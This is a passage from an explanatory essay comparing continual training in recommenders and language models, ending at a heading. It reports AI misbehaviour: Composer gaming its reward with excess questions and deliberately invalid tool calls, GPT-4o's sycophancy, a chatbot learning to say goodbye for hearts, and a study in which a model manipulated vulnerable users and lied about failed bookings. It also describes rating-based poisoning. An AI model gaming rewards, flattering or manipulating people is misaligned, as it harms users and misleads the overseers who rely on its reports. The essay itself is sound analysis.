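In October 2026, two of the same researchers proposed adding a sleep phase, in which a model stores new facts in its weights while limiting how much it forgets. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presents this as a remedy for deployed models that remain "largely static". The approach is more like LinkedIn's daily model updates than Monolith's updates, because learning and consolidation happen at separate times.

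### The two practices compared

| | Recommendation and ad models | Large language models |
|---|---|---|
| Source of data | Logs of what users saw and did | Existing text, then example answers and scored attempts |
| Label | A click, purchase or other action | The next fragment of text, later a score |
| Passes through the data | Usually one, in order of time | About one for most text, more for chosen sources |
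| Speed of drift | Minutes to months | Days for facts, decades for language |
| Weights an update moves | Mostly the embedding rows in use | Nearly all, or a small added set |
| Interval between releases | Minutes to days | Weeks to months |
| Effect of one user on others | Small, but can arrive within minutes | None before the next training run |
| Evaluation | Continuous, on one or a few outcomes | Broad tests before release |
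| Reversal | Restore saved weights and remove bad data | Return to the previous version |

Most of these differences come from how each system gets its labels. A recommender gets an outcome for nearly everything it shows, even if the outcome is only that nobody clicked. In pretraining, the text itself supplies the labels, because the model learns to predict the next token, but these labels don't measure how well the model served anyone. A user who closes a chat may have found the answer or given up. Developers also can't always train on the conversations they have. According to the product profile *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI doesn't train on what customers send through its API unless they opt in.

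How much an operator loses by delaying an update also depends on what the model is trained to predict. Liu and colleagues, the ByteDance engineers who built Monolith, justified online training partly on the grounds that visual and linguistic patterns barely change over centuries, while a user's interests can shift from one minute to the next. That describes grammar fairly well, but not what people write about. A language model trained on news up to 2017 did worse on articles from the next two years because of new names and topics. A better reason to update language models less often is that news can be added to the context as text, which the model can already process. A recommendation model has to learn the appeal of a new video from people's reactions, because that appeal is much harder to write down.

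ByteDance's engineers also point out that a recommender has orders of magnitude more users and items than a language model has word fragments. This helps explain why repeated passes over the training data harm click models more, since a typical item appears only a few times while a common word fragment appears in millions of sentences. The difference also affects the size of an update. Monolith can send only the 400 MB of rows that changed, but training a language model on even one article usually changes most of its dense weights. For a hypothetical model with a trillion one-byte weights, the update would mean copying a terabyte.

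Because every user shares those dense weights, a change that one person causes could spread well beyond the subject she was discussing. In a recommendation model, a click on the rain jacket mostly affects predictions for that jacket and for similar visitors, and later clicks soon outweigh it. According to Transformer's article, malicious users could easily make a chatbot racist if it updated itself on every piece of feedback. Freezing the weights prevents this between releases. The exceptions are systems that learn from their users, such as Cursor's coding models and the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

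Language models are harder to evaluate than recommendation models because no single outcome sums up their quality, but because their weights are frozen, testers have time to examine the exact model that users will get. Returning to an earlier version is easier with language models. AWS plans to offer GPT-6 Astra until at least September 2027, and Fable 5 remained available after Fable 5.1 replaced it. This matters to customers because a new version can break their software. Anthropic lists three such changes between the two Fable models, including that a command forcing the model to use a tool now returns an error. Shoppers can't switch back to last week's recommender, and the company couldn't easily offer it, because last week's weights contain no rows for this week's new products.

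### GEM, an ad model on the scale of a language model

Meta's Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM) combines features of both practices. It learns from ads and from what people do on Facebook and Instagram to help predict how they will respond to an ad, and it doesn't write text. Meta trains it on several thousand graphics processors and quadrupled the computation used for training in 12 months. The model has trillions of weights in embedding tables and billions in dense layers.

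Like a language model, GEM uses attention, which computes how relevant each element of a sequence is to the others. Its sequences are a person's past clicks and views instead of words. These histories range from hundreds of entries to tens of thousands, and padding them all to the same length could waste half the computation. The predicted click rates are also very sensitive to rounding errors, so Meta couldn't simply adopt the low-precision arithmetic that speeds up other large models.

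Meta keeps training GEM after release, unlike language models of similar scale. In its 2025 description, Meta draws this contrast explicitly and says it refreshes such models through continuous online training. But GEM improves the ads people see only indirectly, through hundreds of smaller user-facing models that it helps train. One of the methods is distillation, in which a small model learns to match both the large model's predictions and the actual outcomes.

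This adds another delay. By the time a small model learns from GEM's predictions, they may be out of date, or they may suit Instagram better than Facebook. Meta therefore adds a small component, the Student Adapter, that corrects the predictions using the latest outcomes. For example, if GEM had predicted a 4% purchase rate for a group of ads but the recent rate was 5%, the adapter would learn to raise the prediction before the small model trained on it. This lets GEM lag slightly without making the small model equally out of date.

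Meta reports that GEM raised ad conversions by 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook Feed in the second quarter of 2025. These figures don't separate the benefit of continuous training from that of a bigger model or better teaching. But GEM does show that a company can afford to keep training at this scale when the outcome of each prediction is soon known and small gains in accuracy bring in a lot of money. However, dense layers are only a tiny part of GEM.

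### Do language models need to learn on the job?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, argues that AI laboratories waste their most valuable data by keeping a model's weights frozen after deployment. He estimates that 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computing goes to answering users, and that almost none of this work improves the model. He argues that developers could use deployment to learn what people want from the model and which mistakes it makes.

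Patel's argument depends on the claim that current reinforcement learning methods can teach a skill in advance only if a program can check the task and thousands of copies of the model can attempt it in parallel from the same starting point. Coding tasks meet both conditions. Ordering from a real online shop is easy to check but hard to repeat, because the shop will block a thousand bots. He thinks this is one reason models learned to use computers more slowly than they learned to code. Winning an election or building a company may take years, and nobody can rerun the attempt with one decision changed. A model would have to learn such skills from a small amount of real experience.

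In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Richard Sutton, who worked on continual backpropagation, and Javed say that a model must keep updating because the world is so much more complex than any model of it. They also say that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". Their confidence goes well beyond the evidence, because the published tests of continual backpropagation used networks far smaller than a commercial language model.

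Patel also presents the opposing case. Training may be inefficient, but its cost is spread over billions of sessions, and models already learn quickly from a few examples within a session. If an employee needs six months to become useful, perhaps six months of experience could go into the model's context. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar point in a February 2026 interview with Patel. He said that models need trillions of words of training, but once trained they adapt very well within a context of a million tokens.

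Six months of experience would not fit in that context without compression. An employee who reads and writes 20,000 words a day would go through 2.5 million words in 125 working days, about four and a half times what Fable 5.1 can hold. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes using good summaries and detailed documentation instead, which the model would consult much as a new colleague does. The paper argues that updating weights during use usually causes forgetting, or else achieves very little because a day provides so little data.

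Patel objects that stored context keeps growing with experience. A model saves intermediate results for each token to avoid recomputing them. A hypothetical model with 80 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per layer at 2 bytes each would need about 330 GB for a million tokens, possibly more than its weights take up. Weights stay the same size however much the model learns, and Patel thinks that having to compress experience helps a model generalise from it. Summaries also compress experience, but they keep only what someone thought worth writing down, so they may leave out things like a worker's feel for which customers are about to leave.

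The main question is how much of what people learn on the job they could put into words. Supplying facts, instructions and a codebase's conventions in context already works well. Patel's case is stronger for skills that depend on long practice, though nobody has yet shown that updating a large model's weights from one workplace's experience teaches such skills.

### Separate weights for each user

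Even if a language model could learn reliably from each user, storing and running separate weights for each one would be inefficient, a problem that recommenders avoid. To produce each token, a machine has to read the model's weights from memory, and one read can serve a batch of users who share those weights. If a model's weights took up 100 GB and 1,000 users each had their own copy, the copies would take up 100 TB and each read would serve only one user. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* identifies this loss of batching as a main obstacle to both Titans and Hope. The problem is worse for Hope, because almost all of its weights can change during a session.

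Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the problem by leaving the original weights alone and adding a small correction AB, the same form that LiveUpdate uses for embedding tables. A matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 has 67 million weights, and a correction with k = 16 has about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. At that rate, corrections for the 1,000 users would take about 390 GB, and the machine could still use one copy of the main weights for all of them. According to Transformer's article, LoRA suits small updates better than large changes of skill. A correction also fits only the weights it was trained on, so each new release would require retraining every correction.

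Recommenders need fewer resources than language models to adapt to individuals, because each user's embedding is a small set of personal weights and everyone shares the rest. Language models could adapt to organisations in a similar way. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that a company might pay for a version trained continually on its code, documents and internal messages. Because a senior engineer costs more than $200,000 a year, even an expensive private version could be worthwhile. For ordinary chat, the essay expects models to keep using shared, frozen weights.

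### The forecasts for 2026

Anthropic's staff were unusually optimistic about continual learning. In August 2025, Amodei said the company had some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Transformer quotes both, along with two writers who thought continual learning mattered less. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expected that scaling up existing systems would be enough to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that models could transform the world without continual learning.

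Douglas's forecast has not come true if it meant that the main commercial models would keep learning after release. The Claude and GPT models released in the summer and autumn of 2026 still had fixed cutoffs, and in late October Google Research still described deployed models as unable to acquire lasting new abilities. The forecast was more accurate if a "satisfying" solution can consist of long contexts, notes and search. Anthropic sells Fable 5.1, whose weights are frozen, for long-running work on code and research. On that evidence, Mowshowitz was right that models could become much more useful without continual learning, but we can't tell from it how much more useful continual learning would make them.

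Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* argues that the remaining obstacle is largely trust. Before a company lets a deployed model change routinely, it needs ways to keep out poisoned data, protect privacy, detect forgetting and undo a bad update. Gradient Flow guesses that weight updates will first become common where use is heavy, a lot of money is at stake and feedback is clear. Advertising has met all three conditions for years. Among uses of language models, coding assistants come closest, because a programmer either keeps the suggested code or deletes it.

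## Language models trained on their users' reactions

Programmers who use the code editor Cursor accept or reject a language model's suggestions as they work. In 2025 Cursor's developer began describing how it uses these reactions to update the model's weights every few hours. This feedback loop is closer to a recommender system's than that of any other language model. Chatbot developers also train on their users' reactions, but usually in large batches between releases.

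### Cursor Tab: learning when to show nothing

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit whenever she types or moves the cursor, and she accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Wrong suggestions are distracting, and her next edit is sometimes impossible to predict, so the model has to learn when to suggest nothing as well as what to suggest.

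One solution is a separate filter. GitHub's rival product, Copilot, had one in 2022 that scored each suggestion from 11 features and hid those scoring below 15%. Cursor trained the suggestion model itself instead, using a reward. To illustrate, Jackson and colleagues give an accepted suggestion a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

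0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing a suggestion is better than showing nothing only if the chance that the user accepts it is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15. In general, a reward of 1 − c for an accepted suggestion and −c for a rejected one sets the threshold at c. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's length.

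Training raises the average reward J by a policy gradient, the policy being the model's probabilities for its possible actions. The gradient is

∇J = E[R ∇ log π(a|s)],

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s, and R is the reward that followed. An action that earned a reward becomes more likely, and one that earned a penalty becomes less likely. Suppose that in one situation the model shows its suggestion with probability q = σ(θ), where θ is a single weight. An acceptance changes θ by 0.75η(1 − q), a rejection changes it by −0.25η(1 − q), and showing nothing leaves it alone. The average change is

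ηq(1 − q)(p − 0.25),

so θ rises if p is above 25% and falls if it is below, although nothing in the calculation ever estimates p.

The average in the gradient must be taken over actions chosen by the current weights. Suppose users accept completion A 35% of the time and completion B 45% of the time, giving average rewards of 0.10 and 0.20. If the model now offers each half the time, fresh data push it towards B, as they should. But if the data come from an earlier version that offered A nine times out of ten, the same formula pushes the model towards A, because A's smaller rewards appear nine times as often. Engineers can correct for this by giving the rare examples of B more weight, but that adds noise, as it does with a recommender's logs. Cursor prefers to collect new data after every update. Releasing a new version and gathering the data for the next step takes one and a half to two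 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and almost all of the gain came from users having fewer suggestions to reject. With a starting acceptance rate of 30%, for example, rejections would have fallen by about 30%.

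The Chinese company Tencent has tried training its own code-completion model on the code programmers go on to write. This code shows what the model should have suggested, while a rejection shows only that the suggestion was wrong. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that waits until the programmer has moved on, then takes the code now in the place where the suggestion was offered. A second language model trims that code to the part the programmer needed at the time, and the completion model trains on the result as an example answer.

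Over five months, the acceptance rate for Tencent's code suggestions rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. A model can raise this rate by making fewer suggestions, but the share of all code that came from the model also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%. Engineers were improving the data pipeline throughout those months, so the feedback loop did not produce the gain without human work. They also had to limit the number of training examples in which the right answer was to write nothing, because too many made the model suggest code too rarely. Dong and colleagues also warn that the code a programmer leaves behind may be a quick workaround that a model should not copy.

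### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Most of its training uses simulated sessions. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining on code, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks that imitate real use as closely as possible. But a programmer is harder to simulate than a programmer's computer, and a simulated user always adds some error. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues dated March 26, 2026, describes a further stage of training that learns from real users.

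Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from people's sessions with the current version. Software turns users' responses into rewards, and training adjusts all the weights. Cursor then runs the new version through its test suites to check that nothing important has become worse, and releases it if the results are good. The whole cycle takes about five hours, which is much slower than Monolith's one-minute transfers but very fast for a language model.

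Even when training changes all of a model's weights, a developer can send out only the differences from the previous version. Cursor did this during the main training run of Composer 2, which has about a trillion weights, to update the machines that generated answers. The differences compressed to a few gigabytes because reinforcement learning changes the weights so little at each step.

The short cycle keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so. User reactions are a noisy reward, so training needs very large batches to make progress even with fresh data. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would make progress harder still and make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Longer tasks will make this kind of training harder. Users now typically respond within an hour of an edit, but if an agent works alone for six hours, its weights will be out of date by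 the time anyone judges the result. It will also be hard to tell from the reward which of the agent's many steps went wrong. Partly for this reason, Cursor has since added written feedback on particular steps to the training of Composer 2.5.

In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. The post gives no baselines, sample sizes or margins of error. If the percentages are relative and 10% of messages had expressed dissatisfaction before, about 9.7% would afterwards. These gains are modest, and the largest, in speed, does not measure code quality. Making only safe edits would also raise the share that stayed, so the number of edits matters too.

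Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the code it wrote, and it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. Some clarifying questions are useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many. The rate of editing fell steeply until engineers noticed and changed the reward.

In a second case of reward hacking, Composer learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Tool calls are the instructions by which an agent reads a file or runs a command. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid calls from training, so these calls carried no penalty. If success earns 1 and failure earns −1, for example, attempting a task with a 20% chance of success earns −0.6 on average, which is worse than having the example discarded. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Both hacks relied on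 an action with no penalty. In Tab, engineers had deliberately included such an action, the option of showing nothing.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues concede that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live training, because the model can exploit any flaw in the system that collects and scores the data. But they argue that it is also more likely to be caught, because users trying to get work done will notice it, whereas in a simulation it only raises the score. If the reward truly captures what users want, they say, raising it must make the model better.

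That last claim is true by definition, but it assumes that the reward captures what users want, which is in doubt. In both of Cursor's examples it did not, and training kept reinforcing the cheating while real people were using the model. Engineers caught the clarifying questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, which they could also have monitored in a simulation.

Developers do catch such habits in simulations. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training an agent with simulated users who withheld some of the information it needed. The agent began asking unnecessary questions in other conversations, which the developers reduced by adding graders that penalised them. Cursor's team noticed during simulated training that Composer 2 had begun leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and added rewards to discourage such behaviour.

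Training on real users avoids a problem with simulated environments. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that a model can sometimes tell that it is in a fake environment. It may then learn habits that earn reward only there. Users also object quickly to anything that gets in their way, but their reactions are much less useful for catching faults they can't see. A programmer may keep an edit that works today but contains a security hole, and the model then earns its full reward.

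Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested what happens when the person giving feedback can't see the outcome. Small language models worked on tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. In one set of tasks, the model acted as a customer-service agent and had to change bookings or orders in a database that the simulated customer couldn't see. The judge, a separate model, read the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

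The simulated users' politeness caused problems even when they knew the outcome. In an online shop, the model's average score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week when it trained on attempts that had actually succeeded. In another condition, the judge sometimes mistook a polite farewell after a failure for approval. Three of the five runs learned from one to three such farewells each, collapsed after the first night and never recovered. With a stricter judge, four of five runs stayed close to the best result for two weeks. Their scores then fell, probably because they had too few examples to learn from, although the examples were still accurate.

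Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, models trained on a larger share of failures tended to finish with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81). The models had only 0.6 billion weights in the shop and at most 1.7 billion elsewhere, and they trained on a handful of examples a night, so a few bad examples had far more effect than they would in Cursor's very large batches. But larger batches don't help if most users make the same mistake. On the customer-service tasks, even training on true successes lowered the overall score, so misleading thanks can't explain all of the drop there.

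### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbot users may also reward an answer for its flaws. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, finishing the next day. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

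OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. This time it had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model handled memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

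A small shift in how the reward is weighted can change which answer earns more. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for being liked, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If being liked makes up 10% of the reward and quality the rest, the candid answer earns the higher reward, 0.77 to 0.72. At 30%, the flattering answer does, 0.76 to 0.71.

OpenAI's tests before release gave mostly good results. The offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding and general chat, and those that could block a release on safety grounds dealt mainly with malicious users. None measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines said the model should avoid it. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. But that test was hardly an independent check, because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which measured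 much the same thing that OpenAI had just trained the model to increase.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found this version, known internally as HH, too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Staff set up a channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI released HH anyway because users in the A/B test had preferred it and were more likely to come back daily. The company later called this the wrong decision.

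By Sunday, April 27, complaints had made the problem obvious. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which moderated its behaviour without changing its weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a late-March update called GG, and this took about a day. The rollback removed the worst of the flattery but not all of it, because GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessors.

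OpenAI used ratings from earlier conversations in one training run, then froze the weights, tested them and released them. This was not online updating, so users' approval of the flattering version did not make it more flattering after release. GPT-4o had received five major updates in its first year, whereas a five-hour cycle would have allowed 19 in the four days between the start of the release and the start of the rollback. Ratings of one version could still shape the next, creating a feedback loop, but people had time to interrupt it.

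OpenAI promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results were good and the only evidence of a fault was testers' impressions. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, consider a trial phase with volunteers, and announce even subtle changes. It did not promise to stop using thumbs ratings. In its first, shorter explanation, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback".

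GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating, and outside experts found it safer for people in distress, but some users complained that it was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year, so the pressure to reward whatever brings people back remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also identified almost 50 people who had a mental-health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Three of them died, and nine had to go to hospital. The cases span far more than one weekend in April, and they don't show how much training on ratings contributed.

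A later study in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues helps explain why ratings favour flattery. It found that 11 language models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than other people did, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. In experiments with 2,405 participants, one conversation with a flattering model made people less willing to apologise or repair a relationship. Participants still trusted and preferred the flattering models, according to KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026). Users can therefore sincerely give a thumbs-up to an answer that harmed them.

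### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Meta published a more detailed experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which used the "Love" reaction, a heart emoji that people can attach to its assistant's answers. Only about one answer in a thousand receives one. The researchers trained a model to predict the chance of a heart and used its prediction as a third reward, beside helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (0.3). They then compared three versions of the chatbot in a live test, each on about a million prompts.

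| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model had learned to say goodbye because people often give a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as others to have a heart. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to someone who was still talking. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Meta's reward discouraged questions, which had been a safe choice under Composer's reward.

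Because hearts are so rare, the smaller gain amounts to roughly 1,100 hearts against 1,000. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 19%, which is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person may send many. The larger gain is secure. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts that users later gave. Meta could therefore use it to predict which version users would reward, but not to judge whether the answers deserved it. Han and colleagues note that the model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

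A second Meta team gave users' reactions a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, the team collected new conversations, trained the next version on a selection of them and tested it for a week. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

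The main reward came from paid annotators, because the team found users' signals noisy even after heavy filtering. Of the five signals it tried, it kept two: whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes and whether they gave a thumbs-up. It used these only to help select training examples. This approach protects the model from quirks such as the goodbyes, but less so from flattery, because the annotators were also choosing the more engaging answer. A week-long test of engagement also can't show whether people benefit from talking longer.

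### Manipulating the few who reward it

All these measures are averages, and a model can raise an average by treating some people differently from others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave its answers a thumbs up or down. Each round of training made approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and the updated model then talked to more users before the next round.

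When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. In conversations resembling therapy, it encouraged users to go ahead with drug use or violence. In another setting, a booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see this and disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them their booking had gone through.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users exploitable. Their background notes described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others' notes described independent people who gave sensible feedback. Even when just 2% were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and went on giving the others appropriate advice. Invented approval rates show why:

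| How the model behaves | Approval, exploitable 2% | Approval, other 98% | Approval, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with all | 30% | 80% | 79.0% |
| Manipulates all | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Manipulates only the exploitable | 90% | 80% | 80.2% |

Manipulating all users would greatly lower the reward, but manipulating only the few who are exploitable raises it slightly, so an A/B test would show a small improvement. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% exploitable users, presumably because the benchmark questions contain none of the cues that trigger the manipulation.

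Williams and colleagues tried mixing in ordinary safety training data. Even when it made up three-quarters of the data, it did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, although it improved the benchmark scores. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and instead used deception to talk users out of making them, which was harder for the filter to detect.

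The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in products. The simulated users consistently rewarded harm, and they rated answers far more readily than real people do. In the main runs their approval was the only reward, whereas OpenAI and Meta combined user approval with other rewards. The cue was also conspicuous, though the result held when the notes no longer said outright that a user was gullible. The same paper found similar harms in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion weights. No independent replication seems to have appeared, and one with real users would be hard to justify ethically. There is similar evidence from live products, but of much milder behavior. GPT-4o flattered people indiscriminately, which is why so many noticed within days. If it had flattered only the 2% who welcomed it, there might have been no outcry.

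### Users who mean harm

In that experiment, the minority's feedback changed only how the model treated the minority, but hostile users may be able to change what everyone else sees. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that users who can only rate a model's answers can make it spread false information to others with a small number of malicious ratings. Fake clicks pose a similar threat to recommenders, though their effects spread less widely.

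Microsoft's Tay is a weak example of a chatbot corrupted by its users, though it is the one usually given. Microsoft launched it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after people had induced it to post racist and abusive messages. Many of the worst came from a function that made Tay repeat whatever a user typed, which involves no learning. Tay composed others itself. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but it did not publish enough about the system to show whether the conversations had changed any weights.

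## Training language models on text written by earlier models

A language model can affect its successors even if no developer trains on users' reactions. People publish what it writes, crawlers copy the pages into archives, and developers use those archives to build the next training set. This feedback loop takes months or years, and the text usually isn't labeled as model-written. The feared result is model collapse, a progressive loss of quality and variety in models trained on earlier models' output.

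### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

A bell curve is about the simplest model that can generate data. Suppose someone draws n samples from a curve with variance σ², fits a new curve to them, draws n samples from the new curve, and repeats. The maximum-likelihood fit, which makes the samples as probable as possible, sets the variance to their average squared distance from their own mean. Samples always lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is slightly too small on average. After t generations, the average variance is

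(1 − 1/n)^t σ².

With n = 100, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 generations.

Rare cases disappear first. If the centre of the curve hasn't moved, the share of values more than one original standard deviation from it falls from 32% to 10%. The share more than two original standard deviations away falls from 4.6% to 0.1%, making those values nearly fifty times rarer.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance eventually shrinks to zero even if each generation estimates it by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. With this correction, each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. Repeated multiplication by such factors still tends to shrink the variance, because a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original value.

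Words can disappear in the same way. Suppose a model reproduces word frequencies perfectly and generates a corpus as long as the original. A word that occurred once in the original has a 37% chance of being missing from the copy, and a word that occurred five times has a 0.7% chance. Once a word is missing, later generations can't recover it. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) found that the number of generations before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original corpus, and that a bell curve refitted to n samples each generation loses its spread after about n generations.

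When a model trains on trillions of words, this sampling error is tiny for anything that appears often. But Shumailov and colleagues also describe two kinds of error that more data doesn't remove. A model may be too simple to represent the data, and the training procedure may not find the best fit.

### Nine generations of generated Wikipedia

Shumailov and colleagues tested the loop on OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million weights. They first trained it further on a set of Wikipedia articles, which cut its perplexity on other Wikipedia text from 115 to 34. For each block of 64 tokens in the training articles, the model then generated the next 64 tokens. The next generation trained on these outputs, which formed a dataset the same size as the original. The researchers continued to the ninth generation and ran the whole experiment five times.

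When later generations trained on none of the original articles, perplexity on real text rose but stayed well below 115. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, point to results in an earlier version of the paper reporting this experiment, where perplexity levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the damage was minor.

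Later models produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also some text that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Beam search, the method used to generate the text, probably made the narrowing worse, because it looks for highly probable continuations and leaves out much of the variety that random sampling would keep. A penalty on repeated phrases didn't help and roughly doubled perplexity.

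### Keeping the old data

The main reply came from Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), who studied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* what happens when generated data are added to the old data instead of replacing them. They solved exactly the case of a linear model with d weights that learns from T examples. The model then produces new labels for the same inputs, with random noise of variance σ², and the next model learns from those labels.

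Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the errors that the noise in the first three batches causes in the weights. If each batch replaces the last, the third model inherits every earlier error in full:

e₁ + e₂ + e₃.

If the batches accumulate, the second batch makes up only half of the data when it arrives and the third only a third. The third model's error is then

e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3.

These errors are independent, so their average squares add up. After n generations, the squared error is

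σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

with replacement, and

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

with accumulation. The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations, replacement has multiplied the first model's squared error by 100, and accumulation by 1.63.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues then trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each generation started from random weights. The table gives the average loss on held-out stories, calculated with the same logarithmic penalty used to score click predictions.

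| Model | First generation | Fourth, data accumulated | Fourth, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million weights | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| GPT-2, less random sampling | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Llama 2, 12 million weights | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 126 million weights | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

The slight improvement with accumulation probably comes from longer training, since the fourth model processed four times as much text as the first. But dataset size doesn't explain the whole difference between accumulation and replacement, because the small GPT-2 model still got worse, with a loss of 2.18, when the researchers replaced the old data but generated four times as much. Sampling less randomly made replacement far more damaging, which supports the suspicion about beam search.

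Even with accumulation, the error still rose slowly in a test on photographs of faces, and the generated faces seemed to lose details such as glasses. Average quality can therefore decline only a little while rarer features disappear.

### What counts as collapse

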